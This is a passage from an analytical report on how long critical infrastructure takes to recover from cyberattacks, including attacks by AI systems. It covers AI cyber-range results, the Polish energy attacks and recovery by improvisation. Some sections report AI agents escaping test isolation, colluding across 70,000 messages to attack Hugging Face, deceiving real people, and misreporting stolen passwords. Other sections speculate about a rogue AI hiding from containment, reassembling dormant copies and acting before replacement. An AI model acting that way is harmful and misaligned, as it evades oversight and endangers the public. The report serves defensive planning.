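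Maersk's recovery time depends on what counts as recovery. Staff had rebuilt the directory and 2,000 laptops by the ninth day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, the security chief also says systems were running again in nine days and credits the Lagos copy. Deloitte, a consultancy that worked on the recovery and now advertises it, writes in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding all the technology took five weeks. The business was fully back online after three months, according to Banks.

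Without the Lagos copy, the first of those milestones would have come after about 37 days instead of nine, if Banks was right about the four weeks. This is one manager's estimate of something that didn't happen, but he was closer to the work than anyone outside the company. Cargo was disrupted less than the computers. Banks said 95% of containers arrived on time, partly because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks and file the customs papers later.

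### Other evidence on lost backups and tainted updates

The most direct figures on compromised backups come from Sophos, which sells protection against ransomware and so has an interest in stressing the danger. In early 2024 it surveyed nearly 3,000 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. Of those whose backups the attackers had also compromised, 26% fully recovered within a week, compared with 46% of those whose backups were intact. Compromised backups probably don't explain the whole gap, because attackers who reach the backups have often got further into the rest of the network. Among energy and utility companies, 79% of attempts to compromise backups succeeded.

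A corrupted update can also take a very long time to recover from fully, even if it causes no outage. In 2020 spies hid code in updates to network-management software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the updates, and the spies exploited their access at about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. In March 2021 the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that full recovery could take the government up to 18 months. Most of the agencies' services kept running, so a table of restoration times would leave this case out.

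### The Polish energy sites, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather in Poland, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at 30 or more wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. The country's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later.

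At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware into the controllers that connect each site to the grid operator. The controllers then restarted endlessly and the operator lost remote control, though the farms kept generating electricity. Some of the controllers could check firmware for the manufacturer's digital signature, but nobody had switched that feature on. Even if it had been on, the attackers could have bypassed it through a flaw that the manufacturer later fixed. The attackers also changed the passwords and network addresses of other devices, apparently to slow restoration. Some devices were permanently damaged, according to SecurityWeek.

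At the large heat plant, security software stopped a data-destroying program that had already started on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly modified version and failed again. Signs of an intruder at the plant went back to the spring, but CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same attackers were responsible. A different program, used against the manufacturer, contained a function that an AI language model had probably written. The function was meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

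A Polish minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, The Record reports, but CERT Polska's analysis found that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. It gives no restoration time for remote control at the farms.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) describes another target, a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At about 7:00 the attacker stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Maintenance was under way, so managers first blamed a contractor's mistake. At about 7:30 staff began recovery work, resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The attacker was active in the network until about 10:10.

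The outage was short and no customer lost heat, even though the staff started recovery before anyone had contained or eradicated the intrusion. But reloading the controllers erased their logs, and investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attacker had got in. Before leaving, the attacker wrecked the device used to get into the plant. An attacker who wanted to keep the plant down could have left that device working and used it to stop the turbine again.

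### Keeping systems off on purpose

Operators who suspect that an attacker is still present may leave working equipment switched off. Gruetzemacher expects this to matter most with an AI system that resists removal. Such a system could resume if containment were relaxed too early, so authorities might restore power but leave networks disconnected. If they had cut the power to stop the system, they might disconnect the networks before restoring power.

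He thinks some recovery can begin once the system is contained, although it will be harder than if the threat were gone. For accidents involving AI systems with no hostile aim, he proposes automatic cut-offs that reset quickly and machines that restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them.

The length of the wait depends on how likely an undetected attacker is to reveal itself. Suppose authorities think there is a 50% chance that the threat has survived. If a surviving threat has a 50% chance of revealing itself each week, four weeks without any sign of it reduce the chance that it is still there to about 6%. If the weekly chance is only 5%, four such weeks reduce it to 45%, and reaching 6% takes about a year. Gruetzemacher expects a surviving AI system to stay hidden, so waiting would achieve little unless engineers used the time to search for it or replace equipment.

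Waiting also does harm. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital networks for days could badly disrupt supply chains, and that containment does more damage the longer it takes to remove the threat. A week-long precautionary outage would also outlast the fuel in most emergency generators and cut off many services that had survived the first days.

Past restorations involved very little waiting of this kind, because crews gain nothing by leaving customers without power once they have made the lines safe after a storm. The closest precedents are smaller. In September 2001 the US government grounded civilian aircraft that had nothing wrong with them. Commercial flights resumed two days later, but Reagan National Airport in Washington stayed closed until 4 October. In December 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected SolarWinds software, and not to reconnect the machines that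 ran it until CISA told them to rebuild.

Authorities would also be under pressure to reconnect early. At the National Academies workshop, Bob Blakley of Citigroup pointed out that regulators may put a bank into receivership if it can't do business for several consecutive days. Danzig thought a month's shutdown might be acceptable in some settings but catastrophic for elections, stock markets or war. If governments reconnected early, restoration would take about as long as it has in the past, but the risk of re-attack would be higher.

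### How defenders can rebuild faster

Banks advised companies to assume that an attacker will hit any backup attached to the network. They can disconnect copies in weekly rotation, though he thought nobody had yet worked out how to reconnect them safely in the cloud. An offline copy also preserves whatever was in the system at the time. If an intruder had been inside for nine months, four weekly copies would all date from after the break-in. This is less of a problem for industrial controllers, whose programs may stay the same for years, so a much older copy could still work.

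Replacing hardware removes more of the doubt. Gruetzemacher writes that new network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that a rogue AI was gone, but he doubts that anyone would replace it all unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. Replacement is more practical on a smaller scale. Landau suggested at the workshop that people treat computers as disposable, partly so that they don't trust any one component too much. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, the American advice issued after the Polish attack, recommends planning for control devices that stop working, to avoid long outages. Controllers are far smaller than transformers and easier to stockpile, but a stock that covers 30 sites might not be enough if an attack hit 3,000.

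New equipment and updates still have to come from a clean supplier. A supplier can compile the same source code on several separate systems and check that the results are identical. If each of three systems had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three were compromised would be one in a million. SolarWinds adopted a version of this method after 2020. The method doesn't protect against tampering with the shared source code.

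Operators can also restart in separate parts, as they do in a black start. Suppose the utility with 200 devices divides them into ten isolated groups of 20. If each device has a 99% chance of being clean, each group has an 82% chance of being entirely clean, so on average about eight of the ten groups restart without trouble. If all 200 were restarted together, the chance that every device was clean would be only 13%. Crews may be able to run some groups by hand while specialists check the rest. The US defence research agency DARPA rehearsed restarting a grid under cyberattack in its RADICS exercises.

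The groups have to be separate, though, and operators may wrongly believe that they are. In Poland the attacker reached the smaller heat plant from a wind farm, over a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with both. CERT Polska found that many other organisations had set up such networks in the same way.

An attacker who wants to corrupt what defenders will rebuild from also has to get in well before the outage. At the smaller Polish plant, the attacker spent a week exploring the network first. A longer stay gives defenders more chances to notice. If they have a 20% chance of noticing an intruder each month, the intruder has a 13% chance of staying hidden for nine months. An attacker preparing to hit many companies separately would run that risk at each one, and a single discovery could warn the others. The risk is lower for an attacker who compromises a shared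 supplier, because one intrusion can reach thousands of customers. The SolarWinds updates went out for months before anyone noticed the hidden code.

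## What AI attackers have done and what limits them

To prolong an outage in the ways described so far, an attacker would have to strike many targets, obstruct repairs, corrupt what engineers rebuild from, and get back in after they restore service. By December 2026, AI models could take over a well-protected simulated network without human help. In attacks on real organisations, AI had mostly made familiar methods faster and cheaper. No AI attacker was known to have used all four abilities together.

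### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and measures how far a model can get through an attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

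The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, although it got stuck on the ordinary IT systems rather than the industrial ones. By May a newer version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Neither range had defenders. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

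On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, "Zero Energy". Its builders had spent five months on it, did not plant an attack route in it, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

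AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The simulated network ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI watched it or responded to the intrusion. A router fault gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

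Zero Energy represents a research company's IT network and has no pumps or breakers. AI's results on it are strong evidence that AI can get into the kind of network from which attackers often move on to control systems, but Cooling Tower remains AISI's more direct test of attacks on the control systems themselves.

### Tests on industrial equipment

The American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested two advanced AI models in an isolated laboratory on real equipment, including industrial controllers, a motor and a robot arm. The models succeeded in all eight scenarios, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). In one, they got from the edge of the network to the control equipment in a little over 16 minutes. In another, their first attempt to change what operators' screens showed failed, and they identified the cause and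 corrected it. An attacker who could both reach the control equipment and change the screens might alter a process while it appeared to be running normally.

People had to approve every use of a security flaw and every action with a physical effect, so the tests don't show what the models would have done unsupervised. Firewalls and separation between networks delayed or blocked some actions, and restricting a motor to local control stopped the models from starting it remotely. In other cases the models found a different route. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, and its laboratory represented a factory rather than a power grid.

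The security company Frenos instead tested planning, by asking ten models for plans to attack water and electricity systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 36% of attempts. This gap matters because a company can cut off a customer who misuses its commercial model, but nobody can withdraw a model that an attacker has already downloaded. The gap may not last, since open-weight models are improving too.

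### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. Bahrami and colleagues describe another Chinese campaign in which attackers used Claude for advice and programming for nine months against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. Both campaigns aimed to collect information rather than cause outages.

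In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. Nobody had ordered the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

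Other AI developers and testers had similar accidents that summer. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. In August AISI reported that one of its agents had carried out "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people" online, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*. DataCentreNews UK reports that the agent used deception and social engineering to pursue the objective AISI had assigned, and that AISI contained the agent within about an hour.

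Criminals and other attackers also used AI more. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, some of which took services down, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited old weaknesses that can be exploited without AI, but they worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

On the night of 26 November, staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits in the UK, detected a cyberattack and took a range of services offline as a precaution (The Korea Times, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*, 2026). The prime minister said the attack's speed and nature pointed to AI tools, though investigators hadn't finished their forensic work. Dima (2026), in *Atacul informatic care a blocat sistemele de pensii din Marea Britanie*, reports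 that by 30 November some systems had been down for four days and about 600 officials had moved to the telephone lines. Most payments still went out, although some arrived late. The outage had so far lasted about as long as many that human attackers had caused.

AI-assisted attacks on control systems had achieved less. In January 2026, attackers used Claude to find monitoring interfaces at a Mexican water utility but failed to get into its operational controls, Yeni Şafak reports. In Poland in December 2025, the attackers used the program that AI had probably helped to write on a manufacturer, not on the energy sites. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* described attacks on American energy, water and agricultural companies in August. But malware on a utility's computers doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of its pumps. By early December,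 there was apparently no confirmed case of AI helping someone take over a control system outside a laboratory.

Hackers caused physical effects through software for supermarket refrigerators in Europe, and some British meat suppliers found that their fridges had heated up overnight. Published reports don't say whether those hackers used AI. No cyberattack of any kind had blacked out the US grid or taken control of a US gas pipeline, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a personal newsletter that draws on official records. The NCSC expects AI-powered malware to be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

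### Which of the four abilities the evidence shows

The table sorts these findings by ability. A dash means that the findings described above don't show it.

| Evidence | Many targets | Attacks on repair | Corruption | Re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | One network at a time | – | – | – |
| Booz Allen's laboratory | Several devices at one site | – | False readings on operators' screens | – |
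| Chinese espionage, 2025 | About 30 organisations, few breached | – | – | – |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | One company, about 700 agents | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's test accidents, 2026 | Three organisations | – | Malicious package on 15 systems | – |
| DWP, November 2026 | One department | – | – | – |

The evidence is strongest that AI attackers can hit many targets, partly because attacks have become cheap. At $168 each, a thousand attacks like those on Zero Energy would cost $168,000 in model use, which a government or a successful criminal group could easily afford. But the attacker would still need a capable model without safeguards and a way to reach each network, and some of a thousand real networks would have alert defenders.

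There is some evidence of corruption, but only in a laboratory or on a small scale. The table shows no evidence of re-attack or attacks on repair, partly because the tests weren't designed to look for them. A cyber range test ends when the model wins. To measure re-attack, testers would have to let defenders remove the model and rebuild the network, then time how long the model took to get back in. The real cases don't settle the matter either, because spies have little reason to obstruct repairs. Models can already examine a failed attempt and change their approach, which is one of the skills that re-attack would require.

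### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, gives a general reason to doubt that such attacks would work well. Maschmeyer argues that attackers who work through computer networks have to exploit weaknesses in someone else's system without being noticed, which makes it hard to achieve speed, intensity and control at once. Speed is how soon an operation produces an effect, intensity is how much harm it does, and control is how well the attacker can direct the target system and limit the consequences.

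An attacker in a hurry has less time to learn how the target works, so the attack is likely to do less damage or to go wrong. Doing more damage usually means reaching more machines or better-protected ones, which takes longer and raises the chance of discovery. Precise control also takes long study. Bahrami and colleagues quote a description of this trade-off between speed, damage and control: "a gain in one variable tends to produce losses across the other two".

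Attacks on Ukraine provide examples of each drawback. The attackers who cut power there for about six hours in December 2015 had prepared for many months. A more automated attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. NotPetya did far more damage in 2017, but it spread well beyond Ukraine and even hit Russian companies.

Bahrami and colleagues reply that the trade-off exists because the work is too complex for people to do both quickly and well. An AI system could study many targets at once, notice when a target's software changes, and keep several ways in so that losing one wouldn't end the operation. They think these abilities would reduce the penalty for pursuing speed and intensity together, but they leave open whether AI would eliminate the trade-off or only ease it.

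AI would probably shorten the time needed to prepare an attack but not eliminate it, because an attacker can't speed up everything. Suppose an attack takes 20 weeks to prepare, with 15 weeks spent on analysis and programming and five spent waiting for something outside the attacker's control, such as a maintenance visit or an administrator logging in. If AI does the analysis and programming ten times as fast, preparation takes 6.5 weeks, which is about three times as fast as before. Even if the analysis and programming took no time, preparation would still take five weeks.

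Attacking many targets also creates more chances of discovery. If an attacker prepares intrusions at 100 companies and each has a 1% chance of noticing, the attacker has a 37% chance of staying hidden at all of them. If hurrying raises the risk at each company to 5%, its chance of staying hidden everywhere falls to 0.6%. An AI attacker might be able to work quickly without raising the risk of detection, but the tests described above can't show this, because setting off alarms on The Last Ones carried no penalty and nobody was watching Zero Energy.

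Bahrami and colleagues also use "control" differently from Maschmeyer. Their criteria define it as an attacker's ability to repeat an operation and to change an adversary's behaviour by threatening it. Repeatability matters a great deal for re-attack, but an attacker can repeat an operation without being able to limit its effects. Using AI agents may even reduce control in Maschmeyer's sense. OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a government that let hundreds of agents run a campaign could find them attacking something it wanted to spare.

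Their strongest real example is Israel's series of cyberattacks on Iran, which they say showed both speed and intensity. But their evidence for AI's role mostly concerns processing intelligence and choosing targets, not carrying out the intrusions. They acknowledge that public sources contain no complete example of a strategic AI-enabled campaign.

Results since the paper appeared in March 2026 support its claim about speed. In April, models completed attacks on an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and by December they succeeded against a hardened one every time. There is much less evidence that AI has made attacks on physical equipment more intense, and the accidents of 2026 count against the claim that it improves control. These judgements may soon be out of date. Engadget reports that the NCSC already advises organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

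### What an AI attacker needs to keep running

An AI system that blacked out a whole country might disable itself, because power is one of the five things Gruetzemacher says it needs. How soon a blackout would stop the system depends on how much computing it uses.

A large diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre of fuel per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about 600,000 litres a day, or 17 tanker lorries, and the attack might have closed the depots where those lorries fill up. Ten AI servers drawing 10 kilowatts each would need only 600 litres a day, so a 10,000-litre tank could run them for more than two weeks. A long blackout could therefore reduce an AI attacker to a few copies without eliminating it.

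Those copies would still need working networks to reach their targets, and a control system without power can't receive commands. But stored files survive a power cut. Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies could reassemble themselves from pieces on household devices when the news suggests that authorities are relaxing their precautions, though he expects them to run very slowly. Such a copy couldn't keep a grid down during a blackout, but it might attack again after power returned.

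For now, people also have to deliver the fuel, replace failed parts and maintain the cooling. The research institute RAND considered this dependence in its 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, concludes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI system would fail to cause extinction unless it set that as an objective, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help it and hide its actions, and kept going without people to support it.

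Extinction is much harder to cause than a long blackout, so RAND's findings don't show that a long blackout is unlikely. An attacker that only had to get into control systems might need no human help, and it could cause months of disruption even if it couldn't keep running indefinitely without human support. But to keep a country without power for years, an AI acting alone would need something close to RAND's second and fourth requirements, because it would have to influence events on the ground and maintain its own machines while the economy around them was failing.

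Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system in control could order people to do the work and need not hurry. This assumes the system has already taken control, which is much of what is in dispute. Waiting could still help an attacker, because a system that understood its dependence might hold off until it had robots or a protected power supply. In the meantime, though, its developers might discover its plans or replace it with a newer model. Gruetzemacher suggests a system expecting replacement might take significant risks rather than wait.

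### When this dependence would not protect the grid

An attacker could spare the places it relies on. In the earlier example of ten regions that share repair crews, damaging all ten made recovery take 100 days. If the attacker spared the one region that housed its computers, and that region sent half its crews to help the others, recovery would still take about 95 days. Human attackers have spared selected systems within a single organisation. The attack on Iran's railways in July 2021 destroyed back-end systems but left display servers working so that they could still carry messages, according to Bahrami and colleagues. A blackout is harder to confine because electrical failures can spread along the lines between regions. Investigators would also have reason to search a region that stayed conspicuously unharmed.

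Some sites could keep running through a blackout. Military bases have backup generators, and some AI data centres generate their own electricity from natural gas. Those data centres still need a working pipeline and people to maintain the turbines.

An attacker may also not care whether it survives. AISI's agent in the August incident persistently pursued its assigned task, and an agent with a destructive task might do the same without considering where its electricity came from. Its dependence on power wouldn't deter it, so it could cause a severe first outage and then lack the power to attack again.

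The most realistic exception is a human sponsor in another country. A foreign government could run the models in its own data centres, outside the blackout, and have its own staff maintain them. State-backed groups have already used AI for espionage, so this doesn't require an AI system with aims of its own. Defenders could still cut the network connections the attacker would need into the target country, and the sponsoring government would have to consider retaliation.

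### AI for the defenders

Defenders can use AI to fix many of the flaws that attackers look for. Bahrami and colleagues report that automated systems in the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 86% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37% a year earlier, and patched 68% of all the planted flaws. The systems therefore patched about four in five of the flaws they found. DARPA put the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes.

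AI has found previously unknown flaws too. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite that attackers were about to exploit, and it was patched 48 hours after detection. In February 2026 Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Several models that AISI used to examine its own live systems found critical flaws that its staff had missed and have since fixed. Some of the methods produced many unreliable reports, which experienced engineers had to check.

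These results make intrusions less likely, and would also help defenders close the way in before an attacker could use it again. But a patch protects a power station only after someone installs it. Haigh advises organisations to address weaknesses within hours rather than days. Plant operators often can't do this safely, because they need to test an update and may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install it. A patch written in 45 minutes could wait months, during which an attacker might study it to learn what it fixes.

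Faster detection hasn't yet brought equally fast recovery. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) surveyed more than 330 security professionals who protect industrial systems. Their organisations detected almost half of incidents within 24 hours and contained 60% within 48, but 19% took more than a month to remediate fully. Only about one in five organisations had reported an incident, so that 19% may represent little more than a dozen cases.

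The survey also suggests that a defender might have little time to respond to an AI attacker. An attack that took 15 hours, as the median run on Zero Energy did, would be over before most of the surveyed organisations had noticed it. The comparison is rough, because their incidents mostly predate the newest models and a fast attack may set off more alarms than a slow one.

After an attack, AI could shorten the investigation far more than the physical repairs. Suppose a power company needs ten days to find what an intruder changed and four more to restart. If AI cut the search to one day, the outage would last five days instead of 14. If the attack also destroyed switchgear with the 44-week lead time reported by POWER, full recovery would take at least 44 weeks with or without AI. At most, AI might help engineers find a compatible spare or plan the crews' work.

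The defenders' AI also depends on power and networks. A company that relied on a model in a distant data centre could lose access to it in the blackout, when its engineers needed it to search for the intruder. To prepare, the company could keep a model and a clean set of tools on its own servers, with a generator. Ten servers would use 600 litres of diesel a day, the same as an attacker's ten servers.

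## Improvised repair and physical redundancy

The best reason to expect past recovery times to hold against an AI attacker is that engineers can often restore a service without the equipment they have lost or the computers that normally control it. People have found workarounds for damage that nobody had planned for, and many relied on cables, valves and diesel engines that an intruder can't reach through a network. Recovery may even be faster than in the past, because some past recoveries stalled over contracts and money, and defenders learn from each attack.

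The National Research Council, in *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), expected restoration to be faster after most cyberattacks than after a well-executed physical attack. The exception was hidden malware set to act later, which could bring the problems back.

### Research on improvisation

Researchers from the University of Delaware reached New York within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and spent more than 750 hours over two months observing the response. The city's emergency operations centre had been in 7 World Trade Center, which collapsed on the afternoon of the attacks, so officials set up an interim centre and later a more permanent one. Boats evacuated hundreds of thousands of people from lower Manhattan. In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf call this kind of unplanned activity after a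 crisis "improvisation". They borrow a comparison with jazz, in which musicians start from a tune they know and gradually move away from it.

According to Kendra and Wachtendorf, planning makes people better at improvising. Even a plan that mostly fails may settle who is in charge or where the supplies are, which leaves people free to change the rest. Defenders would therefore have some preparation even for an unforeseen kind of attack. But Kendra and Wachtendorf also observe that departing from a plan can look like failure, because plans are partly meant to reassure people that someone has foreseen the danger. Managers who fear that impression may follow a bad plan for too long, which would help an attacker who had read it.

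The research is less informative about how often improvisation works. Kendra and Wachtendorf use a definition of creativity that requires solutions to be effective as well as new, which excludes failed attempts. According to SSRC's *Strength of a City*, New York also had plenty of help from emergency organisations across the surrounding three-state region, which the attack had left largely unharmed.

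Mendonça and Wallace (2006), in *Impacts of the 2001 world trade center attack on New York City*, found that about 20% of the disruptions to the city's infrastructure involved one system's dependence on another. In the other 80%, the organisation responsible could in principle work on the problem without waiting for anyone else. An attacker who chose targets for their dependencies could make that 80% share much smaller.

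The same researchers later studied how Con Edison, the city's electricity company, restored power. *Factors underlying organizational resilience* (Mendonça and Wallace, 2015) draws on the grid's logs and extensive interviews with staff. It criticises and refines a list of factors that the engineer David Woods thought made organisations resilient, such as how large a disruption they can absorb and how close to their limits they already work.

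### Con Edison's street cables

When 7 World Trade Center collapsed, it destroyed two substations and damaged five high-voltage cables, and the resulting faults disconnected a third substation. The total loss was about 450 megawatts, according to O'Rourke, Lembo and Nozick's *Lessons Learned from the World Trade Center Disaster about Critical Utility Systems*. Five local networks lost power. Another network lost six of its 16 feeder cables but kept running on the other ten, because Con Edison builds its networks with spare feeders.

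Crews couldn't rebuild a substation in a week, so they ran 13-kilovolt cables above ground from areas that still had power. They restored the first network in three days and laid 58 kilometres of cable in eight. According to ENR's *Disaster spawned opportunity to vastly improve utilities in area*, they saved time by laying lines in the streets and burying them only at intersections, so emergency vehicles could pass. Con Edison also set up 82 mobile diesel generators of 1.2 to 1.8 megawatts each. Together they could supply 98 to 148 megawatts, at most a third of the loss.

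The New York Stock Exchange reopened on 17 September, six days after the attack. Con Edison restored power to the last network at 3:51 a.m. on 19 September. Con Edison (2001) said that day that more than 1,900 of its employees had worked around the clock. The company asked customers to use as little electricity as possible. Where a generator was too small for a whole building, its staff disconnected some tenants. Other buildings had no power until crews could get in to turn on their connections.

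Full recovery took much longer. Con Edison opened a replacement substation in April 2002 and announced the removal of the last temporary cable that May (Con Edison 2002). By then it had laid 130 miles of new underground cable. The substation at the rebuilt 7 World Trade Center went into service by 2004, according to ABC7 New York. The improvised cables cut the outage from months to days but left the area without its normal reserves for much longer.

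Con Edison could concentrate on a small area. The day after the attack, it counted about 12,000 customers without electricity, or 0.4% of the 3.1 million it served, and it had roughly one restoration worker for every six of them. At that ratio, an outage affecting 1.2 million customers would need 190,000 workers. This overstates the workers needed, because one Manhattan customer can be an office tower, but it shows how large Con Edison's workforce was relative to the outage.

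The 58 kilometres of temporary cable also needed a live network at the other end, and would have restored no power if the surrounding networks had been down too. The generators didn't need a live network, but at full output they would have burned at least 600,000 litres of diesel a day.

Cutting demand can help as much as adding supply. During a month-long outage in central Auckland in 1998, the electricity company asked businesses to remove some of their lamps, use less air conditioning and turn off idle office equipment. The National Research Council's figures for these measures add up to a fall from 150 to 75 megawatts. With that reduction, a utility able to supply only half the normal load could keep everyone connected. But it would have to reach its customers and persuade them to cooperate, and an attacker could interfere with both by sending false notices.

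### Ukraine's workarounds

After Russian strikes damaged substations around Odesa, engineers reconnected customers in ways that are "not written in textbooks", according to Dmytro Hryhoriev, head of DTEK's Odesa network (Komersant Ukrainian, *Two months of silence and no electricity*, 2025). An attack on 13 December had cut off 60% of the region, and by the end of the month 48,000 customers had no power because of Russian attacks. Hryhoriev expected to reconnect them soon, but said that fully restoring the substations would take one to two years.

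These connections left Odesa's customers with unpredictable power cuts. When demand threatened to overload the damaged equipment, operators disconnected homes and reconnected them once consumption fell. They couldn't schedule the cuts or spread them evenly among customers.

The acting energy minister, Artem Nekrasov, estimated that month that the whole country could have power without outages in two months if the strikes stopped. Russia had damaged about 8,000 megawatts of generating capacity during the autumn, and crews had already restored about half. The strikes continued, so nobody could test his estimate. If it was roughly right, Ukraine's repairs were not unusually slow compared with those after past disasters, and the crisis lasted because Russia kept attacking.

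Imports replaced some of the missing generation without any repair. They covered about 20% of Ukraine's electricity consumption during the winter, according to OSW. In February they averaged about 1.9 gigawatts, or 77% of what the connections could carry. Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop their exports in a dispute over Russian oil. Neither did, although Slovakia ended an agreement on emergency supplies. A country that imports power depends on its neighbours' willingness to supply it, which an attacker might try to undermine.

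Companies and towns added small generators too. Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light* (2026) reports that Ukraine connected more than 5,000 small or renewable generation sites in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Some places reopened boiler houses built between the 1930s and 1950s. Crews took equipment from other power stations, and DTEK had up to 4,000 employees working on repairs. The national power shortage fell from 5 or 6 gigawatts at the end of winter to about 1 gigawatt in March, partly because warmer weather reduced demand and more sunshine increased solar output.

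These measures also had drawbacks. Fuel imports in February were almost 50% higher than a year earlier, and OSW thinks the winter's increase came mainly from people running generators. When heating failed, buildings had to drain their ageing pipes, which often burst and flooded flats when refilled with hot water. OSW also warns that constantly switching electrical equipment off and on wears it out faster.

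Wear matters more in a long campaign than in a single outage. Suppose a circuit breaker can open and close 2,000 times before it needs an overhaul. At ten cycles a year, it would take 200 years to reach that limit. Rolling blackouts that cycle it four times a day would reach it in 500 days. An attacker could cause this wear without attacking the breaker directly, by forcing operators to keep rationing power.

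### Spreading supply out and burying it

Ukraine planned to add 1.5 gigawatts of capacity at small sites before the winter of 2026–27. If the average site supplied 15 megawatts, an attacker with missiles would have to hit 100 sites to remove it all. Dispersal gives less protection against a network intruder if all 100 sites use the same controller, because a single flaw could affect every one. But the Polish wind and solar farms kept generating after they lost remote control, so small sites offer useful protection if they can run without their network connection.

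Small generators also need to be able to run without the main grid. The National Research Council noted in 2012 that American rules required them to disconnect as soon as the grid had problems, and that utilities typically had no plans to use them in an emergency. A town with plenty of solar panels could therefore still lose power. To keep supplying itself, the town needs equipment that sets the voltage and frequency, a way to separate from the grid, and enough storage or controllable generation to match demand.

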